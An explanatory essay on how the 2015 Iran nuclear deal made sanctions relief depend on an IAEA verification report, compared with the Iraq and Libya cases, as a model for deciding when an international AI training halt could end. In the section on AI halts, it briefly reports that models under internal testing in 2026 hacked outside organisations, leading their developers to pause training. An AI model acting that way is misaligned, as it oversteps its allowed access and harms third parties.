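# Sanctions Relief Certified by Inspectors in the Iran Nuclear Deal as a Model for Ending an AI Halt

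## The Iran nuclear deal and the idea of an AI halt

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), or Iran nuclear deal, is an agreement that Iran and six other states concluded in Vienna on 14 July 2015. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme for fixed periods, and the other states agreed to lift economic sanctions. The main relief began on the day that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an outside inspection body, reported that Iran had carried out a list of steps. This was certified relief, meaning relief that takes effect because a named verifier reports that listed conditions hold.

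Governments that agreed to stop training the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems would eventually face a similar problem. A temporary halt needs a way to end and someone to say when it should. No international halt on AI exists today, but calls for slower development grew in 2026. In the Iran deal, rival states wrote down in advance what inspectors would have to report before restrictions came off, and then dealt with the results for ten years.

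### What each side wanted

The six states were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union's foreign policy chief also took part. The Iran Primer's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) reproduces the full text of the deal, which sets out the bargain. Iran wanted an end to the sanctions that kept it out of much of the world's trade, technology, finance and energy business, and it wanted its nuclear programme eventually treated like that of any other state without nuclear weapons. The six wanted limits on Iran's ability to make the material for a bomb, and inspectors to monitor those limits. Iran denied wanting a bomb and repeated the denial in the text.

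Most of the limits concerned uranium enrichment. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards, leaving the gas near the middle richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers link many of them into chains called cascades. Power reactors typically run on uranium enriched up to 5% and research reactors on uranium up to 20%, while weapons-grade material is above 90%, according to WTOP's *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran’s nuclear program faces scrutiny* (2026). Cascades that make reactor fuel complicate arms control because engineers can rearrange them to produce the 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium that are enough for one weapon, as the Center for Arms Control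 and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2021) explains.

The negotiators therefore limited Iran's centrifuges, enrichment level and stockpile. For ten years Iran would run no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type at its Natanz plant. For fifteen years it would enrich uranium only at Natanz, stopping enrichment at Fordow, its other enrichment plant. Over the same fifteen years it would enrich to no more than 3.67% and hold no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It also agreed to rebuild a reactor at Arak so that it could not produce weapons-grade plutonium, the other material states use to make nuclear bombs.

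### Three layers of sanctions

Sanctions on Iran came from three places, and each had its own legal footing.

The first was the United Nations. The IAEA had found that Iran hid parts of its nuclear programme, in breach of its inspection agreement. Between 2006 and 2010 the Security Council adopted several resolutions that required Iran to suspend enrichment and cooperate fully with the agency's investigation. Iran ignored most of these demands (Kerr 2021, *Iran's Nuclear Program*). Some of the resolutions also imposed sanctions, which bound every UN member.

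The European Union had gone further on its own. It barred European companies from buying Iranian oil, insuring Iranian trade or dealing with many Iranian banks, and it cut listed banks off from SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to arrange payments to one another.

The third layer was American sanctions, which came in two kinds. Primary sanctions bind Americans, so a company in Texas may not trade with Iran without a licence. Secondary sanctions penalise non-US companies and banks that do business with Iran. A French bank that finances an Iranian oil sale can lose access to the American financial system even if it breaks no French law, and few large banks will take that risk. The US relief in the deal applied mainly to secondary sanctions. It allowed Americans only a few narrow kinds of trade, such as selling passenger aircraft to Iran and importing Iranian carpets and food.

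The deal promised relief only from nuclear-related sanctions. The Security Council and the EU were to "terminate" theirs, while the United States promised to "cease the application" of its listed sanctions. The underlying US statutes remained law, so a later president could apply the sanctions again.

### The inspectors and the calendar

The IAEA is a UN-linked organisation whose inspectors check that states declare all their nuclear material and divert none of it to weapons. Its Director General reports to a Board of Governors drawn from the member states. The agency had worked in Iran long before 2015 because Iran, as a member of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, has a standing inspection agreement with it.

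"The IAEA is not a party to the JCPOA," Hibbs and Persbo (2015) wrote in *Verification in Iran*, a guide published three weeks after the deal. The agency neither promised nor received sanctions relief, and it had no seat on the Joint Commission, where the participants oversaw the deal and argued over its terms. It took on the monitoring at the participants' request and with its Board's approval. It relied on its own legal authority, though Hibbs and Persbo noted that some of the new tasks went beyond anything Iran and the agency had agreed before.

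The Security Council endorsed the deal unanimously on 20 July 2015, in a text known as Resolution 2231, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The rest of the timetable ran from that vote:

- Finalisation Day, 14 July 2015: the negotiators concluded the deal.
- Adoption Day, 18 October 2015: the commitments came into effect, 90 days after the Council's vote, and both sides began their preparations.
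- Implementation Day, 16 January 2016: the IAEA reported that Iran had taken the required steps, and sanctions relief began.
- Transition Day, 18 October 2023 at the latest: a second round of relief was due eight years after Adoption Day, or sooner if the IAEA reached its Broader Conclusion, a finding that all nuclear material in Iran remained in peaceful activities.
- UN Termination Day, 18 October 2025: Resolution 2231 was to lapse ten years after Adoption Day, unless the earlier UN sanctions had come back in the meantime.

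### What followed

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Iran then exceeded the deal's limits, and from February 2021 it blocked the monitoring that the deal had added to ordinary inspections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program*. It began enriching uranium to 60% in April 2021 and, by the IAEA's estimate, accumulated about 441 kilograms enriched up to that level. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites for 12 days, destroying or badly damaging every enrichment plant except one at Isfahan, whose condition nobody outside Iran knows. IAEA inspectors have not returned to any of the bombed sites since, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In September 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom completed "snapback", Resolution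 2231's procedure for restoring the old UN sanctions. Iran, Russia and China call that step illegal and hold that the resolution expired on 18 October, Iran International reported. A second, larger war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding to end it. Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026).

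The memorandum has not led to a settlement. President Trump wrote on 12 November that the United States does not need a deal with Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). The next day the IAEA asked again for access to Isfahan, where it had noticed regular traffic around the tunnels where Iran probably stores its most highly enriched uranium. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that in early December the talks were stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though much less intensely than in the war's first weeks.

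### What an AI halt would be

An AI halt is an agreement not to train AI systems beyond a stated scale or capability. In training, developers build a model's abilities by running vast amounts of data through it on specialised chips and adjusting it as they go. During a halt, people can keep using existing systems, but developers stop making stronger ones.

Two common ways to draw the line are a compute ceiling and a capability trigger. A compute ceiling limits how many computing operations a developer may use to train one model. It restricts an input, much as the Iran deal restricted centrifuges, and a developer can work out before training whether a planned run would exceed it. A capability trigger starts or loosens a restriction when tests show that a system has reached a stated ability, such as carrying out AI research with little human help. Developers often learn what a model can do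 only after training it, so a capability trigger needs good tests as well as honest reporting.

No international agreement of either kind is in force. In 2026, however, people inside the AI companies began asking for the means to slow down. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI systems doing the work of building their successors. The letter doesn't define the tools. The think tank IFP assessed the letter, called the term "pacing" vague, and offered a version triggered by AI capabilities. Governments would specify which kinds of automated research carry severe risks, set thresholds, and encourage companies to move chips and staff to other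 work once they cross one. Under that version, AI might still advance much faster than it does now. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined legislation to bring one about, though he opposes a general pause.

A brief, small-scale halt has already happened without a treaty. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under internal testing had hacked outside organisations. Both companies paused training on their new models, then largely resumed once they had strengthened their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The companies themselves decided to restart.

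An international halt would need at least the United States and China, which build the most advanced systems. After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI, but their talks have so far been about more modest things than a halt. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, welcomed the dialogue but judged that binding, enforceable agreements were "probably not possible right now". In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Xi Jinping has said that AI should always stay under human control, which commits China to very little.

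The two presidents met again in Washington that month but reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Their governments did agree on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November. After another meeting in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but none of these steps limits AI training.

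### Who says that a halt may end?

If the two governments did agree on a halt, who should say that it may end, and on what evidence? The Iran deal contains one detailed answer, although its drafters wrote that its provisions "should not be considered as setting precedents for any other state". Hibbs and Persbo connected this disclaimer with other countries' worries about their own rights under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Because the disclaimer concerns nuclear law, it does not rule out studying the deal's design.

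Saying that a halt may end involves three different jobs: verification, certification and determination. Suppose a town's health office closes a restaurant kitchen and tells the owner to fix the refrigerator, supply hot water to every sink and get rid of the mice. A week later, an inspector checks the refrigerator's temperature, runs the taps and looks behind the ovens. This is verification, the gathering and checking of evidence on whether a condition holds. She then signs a form stating that all three requirements have been met, and this formal statement is certification. The health office then decides whether the restaurant can reopen. This is a determination, a decision about what follows from the evidence. The office may also consider things that are not on the form, such as unpaid fines or a suspicion that the owner will unplug the refrigerator after reopening.

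The office could also announce at the start that the signed form will reopen the kitchen, with no further meeting. The Security Council did roughly this for Iran in 2015, when it decided in advance that UN sanctions would end once the inspectors' report arrived. But such a promise applies only to the office that makes it, and lasts only as long as that office keeps it. Even if the inspector's form is accurate, a new head of the health office could close the kitchen again the next year because they think the list was too short.

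Writers on the deal do not always distinguish between "verify", "certify" and "determine". The Arms Control Association's *Appendix A*, a summary of the deal, describes the IAEA as "certif[ying]" Iran's key steps on Implementation Day, while the deal's own text refers to an IAEA report "verifying" them. Both words fit, since the agency's staff checked the steps and its Director General then formally reported the result, but making the determination was not the agency's job.

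## How an inspectors' report ended sanctions on 16 January 2016

In July 2015, six months before the UN sanctions on Iran ended, the UN Security Council decided that an inspectors' report would end them. In paragraph 5 of *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015), the Council asked the IAEA's Director General for a report as soon as the agency had verified that Iran had taken the actions numbered 15.1 to 15.11 in Annex V, the deal's implementation plan. In paragraph 7, it decided that "upon receipt" of this report, seven earlier resolutions on Iran "shall be terminated".

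Under paragraph 7, the old resolutions ended automatically when the report came in, with no further decision by anyone. The Council did not reserve a right to discuss or approve the report first. It acted under Article 41 of the UN Charter, which covers binding measures short of armed force, so every UN member had to treat the old resolutions as finished. A government that changed its mind after July 2015 would have needed a new resolution to keep the sanctions going, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) could have vetoed it.

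The IAEA's Board of Governors had no vote on the report either, because the Council asked Director General Yukiya Amano to send it to the Board and to the Council "in parallel". The Board met to hear from Amano on 19 January 2016 (IAEA, 2016), three days after the sanctions ended.

Under the same paragraph, the report's arrival also triggered narrower restrictions. Arab News' *UN lifts most Iran sanctions on receipt of IAEA nuclear report* (2016) listed the main ones, which would last up to five years for heavy weapons, eight for ballistic missile technology and ten for nuclear technology. On 17 January, a state still needed the Council's permission to sell Iran tanks.

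### Preparing the relief in advance

The Council could end its own sanctions with a sentence in a resolution, but not the European and American ones. The negotiators dealt with those in the implementation plan, *Annex V*, which the European External Action Service publishes. Paragraphs 10 and 11 required the EU and the United States to finish their legal work early, to take effect on Implementation Day. Paragraph 14 defined that day as the moment when the IAEA had verified Iran's steps and the other participants "simultaneously" lifted their sanctions, while the UN terminations took place under the Council's resolution. Paragraphs 16 to 18 set out what the EU, the United States and the Council each had to do.

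The EU completed its preparations on Adoption Day, 18 October 2015. EU sanctions usually rest on two texts: a decision, in which the member governments agree on the sanctions, and a regulation, which binds companies directly. Annex V required the EU to terminate most of the economic provisions in its regulation, so that European companies could start trading as soon as the termination took effect. The EU would only suspend the matching provisions of its decision until Transition Day, when it would terminate them.

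President Obama signed a memorandum in Washington on the same day. *Preparing for Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (White House, 2015) directed the secretaries of state, the treasury, commerce and energy to prepare everything, including the end of several executive orders and the licences for the few kinds of trade Americans could do with Iran.

Most of the American relief took the form of waivers. Congress had imposed the sanctions by statute, but the statutes let the executive branch waive particular penalties if it found that doing so served national security. Secretary of State John Kerry made those findings in October 2015. The US State Department's *Contingent Waiver of Certain Sanctions* (2015) covered foreign companies' dealings with Iran's central bank, oil and petrochemical industries, shipping, car makers and trade in precious metals, among others. The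 waivers would take effect only "upon confirmation by the Secretary of State" that Iran had carried out the steps in 15.1 to 15.11, as verified by the IAEA.

The US government published this notice in the Federal Register, its official gazette, on 2 November. Iran could therefore read the exact terms of its American sanctions relief weeks before it finished its side of the work.

### 16 January 2016

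On Thursday 14 January, two days before sanctions ended, officials in Brussels circulated a draft of the last European text, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision concerning the date of application of Decision (CFSP) 2015/1863* (2016). The draft already recorded that the Director General had presented a report confirming Iran's steps, although he had not yet done so. The drafters left the day in January blank.

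The IAEA released *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) late on Saturday evening, Vienna time. The report is five pages long, and only its second paragraph had legal force. In that paragraph, Amano confirmed that his inspectors had verified every step in items 15.1 to 15.11. He used almost exactly the words in which the Council had asked for the report, and he numbered each group of findings to match its item in Annex V, so nobody at the UN had to interpret the report to know whether it was the one the Council meant.

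The UN sanctions ended at that point, without a vote by the Security Council's members. Rockwood (2016), formerly a senior lawyer at the IAEA, wrote the next day that the report had ended them "with immediate effect". The Council's president for January, Uruguay's ambassador Elbio Rosselli, passed the report on to the members that evening, according to Arab News. Security Council Report's *Status Update* (2016), from an independent group that follows the Council's work, reports that the committee overseeing the old sanctions was disbanded and that the president issued a note on the practical arrangements for the new restrictions.

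The European and American governments each had one more step to take. The Council of the European Union, where ministers of the member states meet, had decided in October that its sanctions relief would apply from the day it "notes" the IAEA's report. It did so in *Council Decision (CFSP) 2016/37* (2016), which is Thursday's draft with "16" filled into the blanks. The regulation ending the sanctions on European business took effect the same day.

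Kerry (2016), in *Statement by Secretary Kerry*, took two sentences to confirm that the IAEA had verified Iran's steps and to declare the US commitments on sanctions "now in effect". In *Secretary of State Kerry's Remarks on Implementation Day* (2016), he told reporters in Vienna that he had signed a number of sanctions documents that night before coming to speak. Obama (2016), in *Executive Order 13716*, revoked four earlier orders on Iran and parts of a fifth. Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, and the EU's foreign policy chief, Federica Mogherini, announced the result together.

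Iran tested ballistic missiles in October and November 2015. Davenport points out in *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, January 21* that both tests violated Resolution 1929, one of the seven resolutions that the Council had agreed to end. If lifting sanctions had required a debate, any government with doubts would surely have raised the tests. But missiles were not on the list in Annex V, so the IAEA's report automatically ended Resolution 1929 along with the other six. The United States responded separately on 17 January with new sanctions on eleven people and organisations involved in Iran's missile programme.

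### Was Kerry's signature a second decision?

The UN relief followed from the report alone, while the American relief also needed Kerry's signature. Whether this made the United States a second judge of Iran's conduct depends partly on what Kerry was confirming, which American officials described in two ways. According to the State Department's notice, he would confirm that *Iran had implemented* its steps, as verified by the IAEA, which sounds like an American official vouching for the facts. According to guidance from OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, he would confirm that *the IAEA had verified* the steps, which only required him to read the agency's report. Kerry's statement in January followed the second version.

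There is a good case that Kerry's signature was a formality. He had made the hard judgement that waiving the sanctions was vital to national security three months earlier. In January he added no findings of his own, and he signed on the evening the report came out. The White House later wrote in an official notice that the IAEA had reported, the Secretary of State had confirmed the report's findings, and the United States had lifted its sanctions "as a result".

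Still, the United States had the means to reach its own view. The Iran Primer's *Adoption Day* (2015) reproduces the Energy Department's statement from that day, which offered its nuclear experts to "help ensure that Iran is meeting its key nuclear commitments". Obama also went further than the inspectors in his executive order. Amano had reported that centrifuges were in storage and that concrete filled the openings in a reactor vessel, but he had not been asked to assess the overall significance of these steps and did not do so. Obama used the IAEA's findings as the basis for his own determination that Iran's verified steps marked "a fundamental shift in circumstances" for its nuclear programme.

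If Kerry had not signed, the waivers would not have taken effect. Iran could rightly have complained that the United States was breaking its promise to act simultaneously, but the complaint would not have brought the waivers into force. The UN sanctions would still have ended, because the Council had tied their end to the arrival of the report rather than to Implementation Day as a whole. Foreign banks would then have been free to deal with Iran under the UN's rules but would still have faced American penalties for doing so.

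Requiring a signature also gives the signer some control over timing. On the evening of 16 January, Kerry announced that Iran had released five Americans from custody. He said that the talks about them and the nuclear talks were "not directly related", and no text made the waivers depend on the prisoners' release. But a Secretary of State could have delayed signing for a few hours to wait until their plane took off. No one at the UN could have delayed the end of its sanctions once the report was in.

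Legally, then, the confirmation was a second decision, but in January 2016 an administration that badly wanted the deal to work treated it as a formality. We can learn little from that evening about how officials who disliked the deal would use the same power. American law would also allow a later president to withhold other signatures.

The EU was somewhere in between. Its ministers had to adopt a text, but they only had to note that a report existed, which leaves less room for judgement than confirming something. An AI halt would probably have similar layers, because governments would have to enforce it on their own companies through their own laws. Even if an international body agreed in advance that a verifier's report would end the halt, a company in California couldn't start training until the American rule had also ended.

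### Why decide so early?

Iran and the other governments barely trusted each other, and neither side wanted to go first. For Iran, going first meant shipping out most of its enriched uranium and ruining a reactor core, steps it could not quickly undo, in exchange for a promise of sanctions relief. For the Americans and Europeans, it meant lifting sanctions before Iran had dismantled anything, and so giving up the pressure that had brought Iran to negotiate.

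The word "simultaneously" solved this only in part. Removing thousands of centrifuges takes months, while signing a waiver takes seconds, so Iran had to do its physical work before it got any relief. The negotiators used the October texts to shorten the gap between the end of that work and the start of the relief, and to remove as many chances as possible for someone to back out in between. By the time Iran finished, the EU had adopted its regulation, Kerry had made his findings, and the remaining acts were small enough to complete in an evening.

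If the negotiators had left the UN vote on ending sanctions until January 2016, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could have blocked it with a veto, possibly for reasons unrelated to Iran's nuclear programme. The Council voted in July 2015, when all five supported the deal they had negotiated. After that, any permanent member that favoured relief could have vetoed an attempt to stop the sanctions from ending.

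Resolution 2231 repeatedly specified what would happen if the Security Council did nothing. When the Joint Commission recommended allowing a sale of nuclear equipment to Iran, the recommendation counted as approved unless the Council voted to reject it within five working days. Under snapback, inaction had the opposite effect, and the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

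The Council had tried other ways of ending sanctions on Iraq and Libya, and those cases give some idea of what Iran might have faced if the inspectors' report had not ended sanctions automatically.

### Iraq: inspectors report, the Council must agree

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council kept a sweeping trade embargo in place and set conditions for lifting it. *Resolution 687 (1991)* required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres and anything it could use to make nuclear weapons. A new Special Commission would carry out the inspections for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and the IAEA would handle the nuclear side.

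Paragraph 22 covered the ban on buying Iraqi goods, above all oil. The ban would "have no further force or effect" upon "Council agreement" that Iraq had completed the listed actions. The wording resembles the Iran text, but an inspectors' report could not end the ban without the Council's agreement, which any permanent member could block.

The conditions for ending the other sanctions were even vaguer. Every 60 days the Council would review the ban on selling goods to Iraq "in the light of the policies and practices of the Government of Iraq", which could include almost anything. For the arms embargo it would also consider general progress on arms control in the region, over which Iraq had limited influence. An Iraqi official could not have learned from the resolution exactly what his government had to do to end all the sanctions.

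The Council never gave its agreement under paragraph 22. Iraq obstructed the inspectors for years, and they left the country shortly before American and British bombing in December 1998. A year later the Council tried again with Resolution 1284, which set up a new inspection body, UNMOVIC, and offered to suspend the civilian trade sanctions once UNMOVIC and the IAEA reported that Iraq had cooperated in all respects for 120 days. This gave the inspectors' report a larger role, but the Council only "expressed its intention" to suspend the sanctions, according to a United Nations (1999) press release, so a good report would still have led to another negotiation.

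China, France and Russia, three of the five permanent members, did not support even that. They abstained, along with Malaysia, in a vote of 11 to 0. Iraq refused to let UNMOVIC in until late 2002. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and the Council lifted the trade sanctions two months later, after the government they targeted had fallen.

Paragraph 22 was only partly to blame for this. The inspectors never reported that Iraq had completed the whole list, so the Council never had to choose between a clean report and a member's wish to keep the sanctions. Without such a report, a text with automatic effect would not have lifted the sanctions either. Still, Iraq probably had little reason to believe that full cooperation would end the embargo, because the resolutions did not promise that it would.

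### Libya: both methods in one case

Libya is a better test, because the Council made the first half of the relief automatic and required an ordinary vote for the second. It had imposed the sanctions in 1992 and 1993 over the bombing of two airliners. Pan Am flight 103 exploded over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, killing 270 people, and the French airline UTA's flight 772 went down over Niger in 1989, killing 170. Britain and the United States wanted Libya to hand over two Lockerbie suspects, and in August 1998 they agreed that a Scottish court would try the men in the Netherlands.

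The Council then promised relief in *Security Council resolution 1192 (1998) on Lockerbie case*. The sanctions would be "suspended immediately" if the UN Secretary-General reported that the suspects had arrived for trial and that Libya had satisfied the French judicial authorities about the UTA bombing. Anyone at the airport could check whether the suspects had arrived. The second condition depended on France, which had already told the Secretary-General in October 1998 that he could report it as met.

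The two men arrived on 5 April 1999, and Secretary-General Kofi Annan sent his letter the same day. The sanctions stopped on receipt of the letter, at 2 p.m. New York time, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* (1999).

Some of the governments most sympathetic to Libya disliked the automatic suspension. The African states, the Non-Aligned Movement and the Islamic Group all welcomed the relief but thought the Council should have passed a formal resolution, which the African group said would "put the matter on a sound legal basis". Their worry is understandable, because automatic relief gives a nervous bank or airline no new decision to point to, only an old resolution and a letter. The Council helped by acknowledging the suspension in a press statement that afternoon and a formal statement three days later.

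Lifting the sanctions altogether required Libya to comply with everything the Council had demanded since 1992, including cooperation with the trial, compensation and a renunciation of terrorism. When Annan reported on these demands in June 1999, the trial had not begun, so he could not give "any factual information" on whether Libya was cooperating with it, only on what it had promised. The following month the Council praised Libya but declined to lift the sanctions. The United States argued that no one could judge Libya's cooperation until after the trial, according to BBC News' *UN Retains Libya Sanctions* (1999).

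The sanctions stayed suspended for more than four years. By the summer of 2003 Libya had agreed to pay up to $2.7 billion to the Lockerbie families, and the Council was ready to vote, but France was not. The UTA families had received about $33 million in 1999, and France wanted more for them once it saw the Lockerbie figure (Ganley, 2003, *France Lifts Veto Threat After UTA Deal*). The Council put off the vote several times while France threatened a veto. The families signed a new deal in Tripoli on 10 September, and France dropped its threat the next day. On 12 September the Council lifted the sanctions by 13 votes to none, with France and the United States abstaining.

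This is the strongest evidence in either case for what Iran's negotiators did in 2015. The country, the bombings and the Council were the same, but automatic relief arrived within hours of the event that triggered it, while one permanent member held up relief by vote because it wanted better terms. France's complaint was reasonable, and the delay did get the families more money. A government that values that kind of leverage would see the later vote as an advantage, but Iran would have dismantled much of its nuclear programme by the time of any vote and had good reason to fear a similar delay.

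The Washington Institute noted that the Security Council could bring back its suspended sanctions on Libya only with a new resolution, so any permanent member could have blocked their return. Libya therefore got relief quickly, and it would have been hard to reverse even though the sanctions were only suspended. In Iran's case, the other governments accepted quick relief but insisted that it be easy to reverse.

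The UN's decisions also had no effect on American law. Oil & Gas Journal's *US takes wait-and-see attitude on Libya sanctions removal* (2003) reported that American oil companies still could not make new investments in Libya when the Council lifted its sanctions in September 2003, and quoted a State Department spokesman as saying the US sanctions were "imposed for their own reasons". Iran's negotiators, unlike Libya's, got American relief written into the same timetable as the UN's.

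Sanctions relief could take effect automatically for Libya because the trigger, the arrival of two men by plane, was easy to verify. This would not have worked for the Council's other demands, because Annan could not have certified that a government had given up terrorism. The Iran deal's negotiators had to find equally clear triggers in a nuclear programme with thousands of centrifuges, several sites and a long history of concealment. They settled on the eleven items in Annex V.

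## What the inspectors were asked to confirm, and what ended by date instead

The IAEA's report of 16 January 2016 divided the eleven items in Annex V into forty findings. Almost every finding describes something an inspector could count, look at or receive in a letter. The table gives the main findings under each item and sorts them by kind.

| Item | What Iran had done | Kind of finding |
|---|---|---|
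| 15.1 Arak reactor | Removed the reactor vessel and filled its openings with concrete; stopped making fuel for the old design | Physical act, ban |
| 15.2 Heavy water (for the Arak reactor) | Kept its stock to 130 tonnes or less | Count |
| 15.3 Natanz | Left no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, in place; enriched to no more than 3.67%; stored the other machines | Count, physical act |
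| 15.4 Centrifuge research | Tested only the permitted models in the permitted numbers; disabled one research cascade | Count, physical act |
| 15.5 Fordow | Stopped enriching; took out all nuclear material; kept no more than 1,044 centrifuges, all in one wing | Ban, physical act, count |
| 15.6 Plans and definitions | Handed over its long-term enrichment plan; agreed how to describe and measure centrifuges | Notice, arrangement |
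| 15.7 Uranium stocks | Kept no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, enriched up to 3.67% | Count |
| 15.8 Centrifuge manufacture | Built no new IR-1s while it had more than 500 spares | Ban, count |
| 15.9 Inspection access | Completed the practical arrangements at each site | Arrangement |
| 15.10 Wider inspection rules | Notified the IAEA that it would apply them | Notice |
| 15.11 Centrifuge parts | Declared its stock of key parts and where it made them | Notice, count |

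### Why each item had a yes or no answer

The counts are ceilings, which are easier to check than exact figures. For item 15.3, inspectors needed to know whether one plant at Natanz held more than 5,060 centrifuges of one model, not how many centrifuges Iran had ever built or how well they worked. The 300-kilogram limit applied to uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, and included the same uranium in other chemical forms. The negotiators had already settled what counted towards that limit, so the inspectors only had to measure the amount.

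The other governments wanted to know that Iran would not later use the Arak reactor vessel to make plutonium. Inspectors could not check a future decision, so the negotiators chose to have the vessel's openings filled with concrete. This made the vessel unusable, and inspectors could see that it had been done. At the smaller pilot plant at Natanz, Iran also removed the rotors from one cascade and injected epoxy resin into its pipes.

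Few of the physical acts were this final. Iran moved its surplus Natanz centrifuges into another hall at the same site, where the IAEA monitored them continuously. In *Iran's Nuclear Disarmament*, a study from a Washington think tank critical of the deal, Kittrie, Stricker and Taleblu (2025) object that Iran could store more than 1,000 advanced centrifuges and keep developing new ones. They think this is why Iran could rebuild its programme so quickly after 2018. Inspectors can confirm that a machine has been stored as easily as that it has been scrapped, but a stored machine can be used again.

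For the notices, Iran only had to send a message. In a letter of 7 January 2016, it told the IAEA that it would provisionally apply the Additional Protocol, before Iran's parliament had ratified it. The protocol adds to Iran's inspection agreement by giving inspectors more information and short-notice access to more places. Iran also promised to report any new nuclear facility as soon as it decided to build one. The old rule required only 180 days' notice before nuclear fuel arrived. Amano could confirm that Iran had made these promises but not that it would keep them, and in February 2021 Iran announced that it would stop applying both the protocol and the new reporting rule.

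In *Iran and Nuclear Verification*, Findlay (2024) considers these first steps in some respects the easiest part of the deal to verify. Once Iran had declared which machines were in a hall, any extra machine was a breach that inspectors would normally detect. The negotiators had also learned from earlier, loosely worded agreements with Iran and defined their terms precisely. Verification was more demanding after 2016 because Iran could continue enriching within the limits and inspectors had to keep monitoring it.

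Amano's findings were true "as of 16 January 2016". One of the forty was out of date by 17 February, when the IAEA measured Iran's heavy water at 130.9 tonnes, slightly over the limit. The excess hardly mattered, because Iran had already set aside 20 tonnes for export under the agency's seal, and the shipment left within a week.

### What was not on the list

Amano confirmed that Iran was not enriching above 3.67% "at any of its declared nuclear facilities". The word "declared" matters because Iran had built both Natanz and Fordow in secret. Inspectors need the wider access in the Additional Protocol to look for secret sites, and Iran had last allowed that access in 2006. The IAEA restarted that work on 16 January 2016, the day the main sanctions ended. Iran therefore got its relief before inspectors had used the wider access to search for anything hidden.

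No one asked Amano about Iran's intentions either, and counting centrifuges would not have revealed them. Findlay believes that Iran agreed to the deal sincerely, but that its leaders presumably also hoped the nuclear work the deal allowed would bring them closer to being able to build a weapon. All forty findings could be correct whether or not he is right.

### Closing the file on past weapons work

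The negotiators kept Iran's past weapons work off the list and dealt with it separately. In 2011 the IAEA had set out evidence that Iran had done work relevant to a nuclear bomb in twelve areas, from detonators to missile warheads. On the day the deal was concluded, Iran and the agency signed a "road-map" for resolving the open questions by the end of 2015. Iran would submit written explanations by 15 August, the agency would send back questions, experts would meet in Tehran, and Amano would deliver a final assessment by 15 December. Iran could complete its part of this process even if its answers were unconvincing.

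Iran completed them on time, but some of its answers were not convincing. At Parchin, a military site, satellite images indicated that Iran had installed a large cylinder in 2000, which the IAEA suspected was a chamber for testing explosives. After the agency asked to visit in February 2012, images showed Iran demolishing five other structures and scraping the ground over a wide area. When Amano went there in September 2015, he found no cylinder. Iran said it had always used the building there to store chemicals for explosives, but samples from the site contained no trace of them. Amano wrote that Iran's activities at the site had "seriously undermined" the agency's ability to verify what had happened.

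The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive until the end of 2003. Iran had also done some further work up to 2009, including computer modelling of such a device. The work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some of the necessary skills. Iran denied having had a nuclear weapons programme.

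In January 2016 Amano wrote that the agency "has verified and confirms" Iran's steps, but in this assessment he mostly wrote that it "assesses" what Iran had done. He used "verified" for a narrower point, that two workshops described in the evidence existed, but he had received no further information about what people had made there.

The Board of Governors closed its file on Iran's past nuclear activities on 15 December 2015. In its resolution, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action implementation and verification and monitoring* (IAEA, 2015), the Board noted Amano's assessment and the completion of the road-map on schedule, then ended its consideration of the matter without declaring the questions answered. *IAEA Board Agrees to Close File on Iran’s Past Nuclear Activities* (Norman, 2015) reported that the vote was unanimous and kept Iran on track for sanctions relief.

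Critics objected at once. *U.N. Watchdog Decides to Close Nuclear Weapons Probe of Iran* (Murphy and Nasralla, 2015) quotes the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that follows Iran's programme closely, as saying that Iran's cooperation was "certainly not sufficient" to close the file. Kerry replied that the vote would "in no way preclude" the IAEA from investigating if it had reason to suspect new covert work (Tasnim, *Kerry Welcomes IAEA Decision to Close Iran's PMD Case*).

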